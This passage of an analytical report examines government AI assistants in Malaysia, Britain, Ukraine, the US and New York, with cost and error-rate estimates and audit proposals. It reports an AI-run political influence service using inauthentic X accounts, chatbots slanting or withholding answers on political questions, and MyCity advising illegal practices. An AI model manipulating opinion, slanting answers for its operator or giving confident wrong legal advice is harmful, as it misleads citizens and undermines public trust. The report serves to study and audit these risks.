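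| Ten times the reach | 20% | 10 points | 30% | 0.60 points |
| Intent disclosed, halving the shift | 2% | 5 points | 30% | 0.03 points |
| Most persuasive AI in the 2025 study | 2% | 16 points | 30% | 0.10 points |
| Fading as in the 2026 study | 2% | 10 points | 14% | 0.03 points |
| No fading at all | 2% | 10 points | 100% | 0.20 points |
| Television advert | 60% | 1 point | 30% | 0.18 points |

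Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, but reach can grow far more than the other two. It could rise fifty-fold, while the best persuader in the 2025 study would raise the shift by little more than half, and a permanent effect would multiply the total by only about three. Because of its greater reach, the advert does three times as well as the chatbot in this example, although it changes each viewer's opinion far less. Lin puts the usual effect of political adverts at 0.5 to 2 points.

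Greater reach would also tend to lower the shift, because the first people to talk politics with a chatbot are probably the most willing to listen. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting. Outside an experiment, people also hear the other side. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned research review, that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

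AI lowers the cost of holding the conversations, but not the cost of getting people to start them. In the starting case, the chatbot holds a million conversations. At ten minutes each and the £140 an hour that the fundraisers earned in the 2026 study, human persuaders would cost about £23 million, or nearly £800 for each of the 30,000 lasting changes. If a chatbot costs five pence per conversation, the total falls to £50,000, or less than £2 per change. But if the government also has to spend £2 on advertising to bring each person to the chatbot, the total rises to about £2 million, nearly all of it for advertising.

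AI's low cost matters more when people use it without being recruited. A government assistant that citizens already use for tax or benefits has no recruitment cost, and it can talk to them repeatedly as the effect fades, though nobody has yet shown that repeated conversations sustain a change in opinion. It can also serve groups too small to justify human staff, such as speakers of a minority language. Suppose 20% of citizens asked such an assistant about a policy, a slight slant in its answers moved them by 3 points, and 30% of that shift lasted. The government would have changed overall opinion by 0.18 points, three times the starting case, just by answering questions and without running a campaign.

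## Government AI assistants already in use

Several governments already run AI assistants for citizens. Most explain how to use public services, such as renewing a passport or claiming a benefit. Malaysia's is a fact-checker, so it labels claims as a counter-disinformation unit does, but in private conversations with individuals.

### How an assistant produces an answer

Most of the newer systems use retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a fixed collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, and a language model writes an answer from those passages. Operators can update the assistant by editing a web page, without retraining the model.

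Governments rarely publish the details. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, described every step of a system they built to compete with the official chatbot on Portugal's gov.pt portal, which covers more than 2,300 public services. They split the portal's pages into paragraphs. When someone asks a question, the software scores paragraphs on whether they use the same words as the question and on whether they are close to it in meaning. It then adds up the scores for each page:

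page score = Σ (0.5 × word match + 0.5 × closeness in meaning)

The model first checks up to ten of the best-matching titles to determine whether the question concerns public services. If it doesn't, the assistant tells the user so and suggests rephrasing. If it does, the model receives up to three pages, the question and its standing instructions, and writes the answer. Officials can review its answers only in tests before release and in logged conversations afterwards.

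Each step can introduce an error. The official page may be out of date, the search may miss the right page, or the model may fill a gap with something from its training data. Slant can enter at the same steps or through the instructions, which can put a subject off limits.

The model behind an assistant may have political leanings of its own. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Biased answers from Grok mostly leaned right, while those from the other three leaned left. A government assistant confined to approved pages should make far fewer factual errors, but Claude and Gemini power GOV.UK Chat and Ukraine's Diia.AI, and their leanings could still affect how those assistants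 word an answer.

### Malaysia's AIFA

Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, launched the Artificial Intelligence Fact-Check Assistant, or AIFA, on 28 January 2025. The country's internet regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), runs it. People can check a doubtful message by sending it to a WhatsApp number or by using the regulator's existing fact-checking website, Sebenarnya.my. WhatsApp is a sensible choice because Malaysians forward many rumours on it that fact-checkers can't see. According to Malay Mail (2025), AIFA could check only text at first, with images and video to follow.

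AIFA works in Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil. It also has some ability in Kadazan-Dusun and Iban, languages of Malaysian Borneo, according to *Combating scams and disinformation* (Najib, 2025). It takes its answers from official sources such as Sebenarnya.my, and if it has no answer it suggests credible places to look.

The Star's *MCMC AI fact-checker gets 57,000 queries since Jan launch* reported that AIFA had received 57,782 queries by late February, an average of 2,140 messages a day. That is about one query for every 600 Malaysians. The regulator was still promoting AIFA in June 2026 (Jikur, 2026, *AIFA*), but it does not appear to have published later usage figures or any test of accuracy. The state news agency, Bernama, reported that users praised AIFA's speed and efficiency, which is little evidence that its answers were right.

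The regulator has since promised to add reference sources, write user guidelines and study patterns in what people ask, according to Malaysiakini's *MCMC to enhance AI fact-check chatbot with new data for better accuracy*. None of these changes would let anyone outside MCMC check the answers. By studying the questions, MCMC would also learn which rumours are circulating in private messages.

MCMC also asks platforms to remove content it considers fake. In 2024 they took down 17,245 of the 19,546 items it asked them to remove, or 88%, according to Viet Nam News' *Malaysia uses AI to combat online fake news* (2025). The British unit flagged 785 posts in its busiest year. MCMC licenses large social media companies, which gives them more reason to comply with its requests. There is no evidence that it uses AIFA's messages to find posts to remove, but the same office handles both.

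The Centre for Independent Journalism, a Malaysian press-freedom group, welcomed AIFA as a positive effort but asked for safeguards. Its statement, which Aliran's *Concerns over deployment of Aifa the chatbot* reprints, makes four recommendations:

- human oversight of the chatbot, with an independent body drawn from several sectors that could also settle disputes
- openness about the algorithms or data
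- regular independent audits for bias and effects on human rights
- public education in checking information

The group's director, Wathshlah G. Naidu, also wanted disinformation clearly defined so that the government could not use the chatbot to control "prevailing narratives", according to Free Malaysia Today's *CIJ wants ‘disinformation’ to be clearly defined for Aifa chatbot* (2025). She pointed out that Malaysia's data protection law exempts the government, so people who send messages to AIFA can't rely on the law's protection.

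The dispute body is the best of these ideas and the hardest to put into practice. Newspapers can't dispute verdicts they never see, so it could work only if MCMC also published AIFA's verdicts, or at least a searchable list of the articles AIFA had judged.

### Claims about the government

MCMC has not published any rule on how AIFA treats accusations against ministers. An assistant that relies on official sources will tend to answer questions about them with the ministry's denial, or not at all if there is no denial. In Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots risk bias, censorship, say journalists* (2025), Radzi Razak of the journalists' group Gerakan Media Merdeka warned that a government chatbot could play down certain issues or call legitimate criticism fake. He based this on the government's past use of laws against critics, not on any answer from AIFA.

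Najib, whose Democratic Action Party is in the governing coalition, expects any pro-government bias to go viral. A false denial might go viral if someone shared a screenshot. But if the assistant returned no information on embarrassing stories, the bias would be much harder to catch, because each user would see only one unhelpful reply. A tester could detect it by sending AIFA a hundred true stories that embarrass the government and a hundred equally well-reported ones that don't, then comparing how often it confirms each kind.

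On 29 September 2026 US President Trump launched America.gov, an AI assistant built with Google that draws on more than 29,000 official sources and cites them in its answers, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). Its answers that day stated that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election, which Trump says he won. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that the assistant's answers were generally based on evidence even when government records contradicted the president.

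The next day the chatbot answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reported that some users got answers and others got refusals. The headline on Weissert's (2026) *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* attributes the change to the White House. An AFP story in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), describes the cause as unclear. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated. The chatbot still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever.

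A rule against political commentary is reasonable for an official assistant, but the result of a presidential election is public record. The timing suggests that someone tightened the rules after the answers embarrassed the president, although a gradual software update or ordinary variation between answers could also explain why users got different replies. Only the operator's record of changes could show which explanation is correct.

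### What a small error rate means

No one has published AIFA's error rate, so suppose that 2% of its answers are wrong. At 2,140 messages a day, that makes

2,140 × 0.02 ≈ 43 wrong official answers a day, or about 15,600 a year.

EUvsDisinfo took about a decade to collect 18,464 entries of every kind, right and wrong.

| Assumed error rate | Wrong answers a day | Wrong answers a year |
|---|---|---|
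| 0.5% | 11 | 3,900 |
| 2% | 43 | 15,600 |
| 5% | 107 | 39,100 |
| 10% | 214 | 78,100 |

These figures are probably somewhat high for any given rate, because some messages will be greetings or repeats, and the launch publicity may have raised the daily average. They also assume that errors are spread evenly. If one Sebenarnya.my entry were wrong and a fifth of a day's messages concerned that rumour, AIFA could give about 430 people the same wrong answer in a day. Correcting the entry would fix later answers but would not reach those people unless MCMC messaged them again.

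### GOV.UK Chat

Britain has moved slowly. About 1,000 people took part in the first trial of GOV.UK Chat in late 2023, and the agency that runs the website published the results in January 2024. Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, but the answers weren't accurate enough for a government website. Some users also dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name. An official logo may therefore make people less alert to an assistant's errors, even if it makes little difference to how they respond to a written correction.

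A second trial in late 2024 was open to up to 15,000 business users. The developers had added rules to stop the assistant from taking political positions, answering illegal requests or revealing sensitive financial information. Two larger pilots followed in 2025. The assistant previously used OpenAI's technology but now runs on Anthropic's Claude and draws on about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, according to Biometric Update's *GOV.UK Chat rolls out in beta as GDS plans agentic AI deployments*. The GOV.UK app offers it to users as an "experimental AI tool", according to Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025).

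Official records describe the current version as "beating industry standards" for accuracy, but Biometric Update gives no figure and doesn't name the standards. The developers test answers automatically and by hand, and try to make the assistant fail. Every answer comes with links to its sources and a reminder to check them. The links are useful to someone who wants to confirm a deadline, but less useful to people who turned to the assistant because they couldn't make sense of the pages.

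### Ukraine's Diia.AI

Ukraine's assistant also carries out services. A citizen who types a request for an income certificate gets an email when it is ready and receives it in their account on Diia, the state's online portal. According to OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026), someone who reports damage to their home gets help applying for compensation. The income certificate was the first service the assistant could complete inside the chat, and GovInsider's *Ukraine launches world’s first government AI agent* reported plans for five more.

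Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the developers trained further on material from Ukrainian government sites. A filter blocks harmful or suspicious requests, and data from state registries stays off the cloud. Users can rate an answer as effective or ineffective, and the developers use these ratings to adjust the model.

That kind of feedback suits a service, because citizens know whether the certificate arrived and whether the income on it is theirs. But people who believe a rumour may mark a fact-checking model's correct answer as ineffective, and training on their marks would push the model towards telling people what they already think.

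Estonia chose chatbots that pick out keywords and infer what the user wants, rather than ones built on generative models. This makes them clumsier in conversation but unlikely to invent an answer.

### Assistants that gave wrong advice

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, showed that the chatbot was telling users that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. City or state law forbids all three.

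Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, with stronger warnings that its answers might be incorrect and were not legal advice. A warning doesn't help much when the service exists to tell people what the law requires, and a landlord who breaks the law by following its advice is still responsible. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would scrap the chatbot to save money.

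Malaysia's digital department acted faster with a different chatbot, the one in its MyGOV app. Wong (2025), in *MyGOV quietly shuts down AI chatbot after it starts talking nonsense*, found that the chatbot named the wrong communications minister and described a senior civil servant as a Filipino actor. Asked about a new cash benefit and a cut in petrol prices due the following month, it said both had started in July 2022. The department disabled the chatbot the same day.

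The kind of error may largely explain the difference in speed. Any Malaysian journalist could see that the minister's name was wrong, but it took someone who knew housing law to notice New York's mistake. People usually ask a government assistant about subjects they don't know well, so its plausible errors are the most likely to go unnoticed.

Singapore has made more modest claims about its assistant. When it began testing a government information chatbot in August 2026, its agencies said the chatbot would not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

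### What an outsider would need

Agencies tend to publish what an assistant is for, how many people use it and sometimes which model it runs on. As the table shows, little of what they publish concerns accuracy.

| Assistant | Main job | Public evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIFA, Malaysia | Checks claims | None from the regulator |
| GOV.UK Chat, Britain | Explains services | Early trial results; later a claim without a figure |
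| Diia.AI, Ukraine | Explains and delivers services | None in the OECD's description |
| MyCity, New York | Advised businesses | Errors that journalists found |
| America.gov, United States | Explains services | Early tests by outside groups |

Anyone can test an assistant by asking it questions, as the journalists in New York did. Branco and colleagues offer a more systematic method. They wrote 125 questions whose answers appear on the Portuguese portal, 12 that had nothing to do with public services, and 9 that sounded relevant but had no answer there, such as how to claim a refund for a Tarot reading. They then reworded all 146 in a longer, more confusing form. The nine relevant-sounding questions without answers are especially useful because they show whether an assistant admits it doesn't know.

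This method measures whether an assistant repeats the official site faithfully. That isn't enough to test a fact-checker like AIFA, because the official site might be wrong. Independent checkers would have to judge the claims themselves. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun publishing its own benchmark of AI chatbots with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, and a similar body could test a government's assistant.

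Questions from outside can't show what real users ask or how often they get wrong answers. For that, auditors need a random sample of logged conversations with the personal details removed. The sample needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

where *p* is the expected error rate and *e* the margin of error. To estimate a 2% rate to within one percentage point, auditors would have to check about 750 answers, roughly a third of what AIFA received in a day. Testing its four main languages separately would take about 3,000. This is affordable for a regulator, and it would answer the Centre for Independent Journalism's worry that AIFA might misread slang or coded language in some of them.

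Auditors would also need the list of approved sources, the assistant's instructions and refusal rules, and a dated record of every change to them or to the model. A sample of answers from 30 September would have shown that America.gov had become less likely to discuss elections, but only the change record could show who decided that and why.

An agency can make it harder to use the logs for monitoring by removing names and numbers, deleting conversations after a fixed period, and showing the sample to auditors but not to the officials who flag posts.

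### Looking for AI that campaigns

No government appears to openly run an AI system that starts conversations with its own citizens to change their political views. The State Department's cable recommended that embassies use AI tools for messages aimed at foreigners. The most detailed recent case of domestic AI campaigning comes from Malaysia, and it is unclear who was behind it.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a company in Istanbul, had used Claude to build a political influence service and was selling access to it. Koh (2026) reports in *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds* that the operators gave Claude real census and electoral data to profile Malaysian constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. They also used it to run more than 1,000 accounts on X, which behaved like ordinary users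 for a while before joining a campaign. Customers could choose on a dashboard how many artificial views each target would get. Anthropic saw no sign that the operation had gained much traction.

Anthropic also saw a request in support of the sitting prime minister. MCMC, the regulator that runs AIFA, denied any part in the activity, and Saiful Haizan's *Laporan Anthropic* (2026) quoted its statement that such work was outside its mandate. Utusan Malaysia's *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik* (2026) also reported the denial. In November the government asked Anthropic for information about the operation, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026).

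The request for messages that would help the prime minister could have come from a party, a wealthy supporter or the company itself, demonstrating its product, rather than from the government. Anthropic could see what the operators typed into its model but not necessarily who paid them, so its report is good evidence of what the tool did and weaker evidence of whom it served. The denial is also untested, since no outside body has published a check of the regulator's records.

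Official assistants could also drift towards campaigning. Najib notes that users can forward AIFA's answers to their WhatsApp groups, so the government's verdict reaches people who never asked for it. WhatsApp marks these messages as forwarded but doesn't name the original sender, so readers would know they came from the government only if the text identified AIFA.

In Britain, the Government Digital Service advertises its app as making dealings with government "more personalised and proactive". At present this means features such as saved topics and links to the local council. If the app began prompting GOV.UK Chat users about the merits of a policy they hadn't asked about, that would be campaigning.
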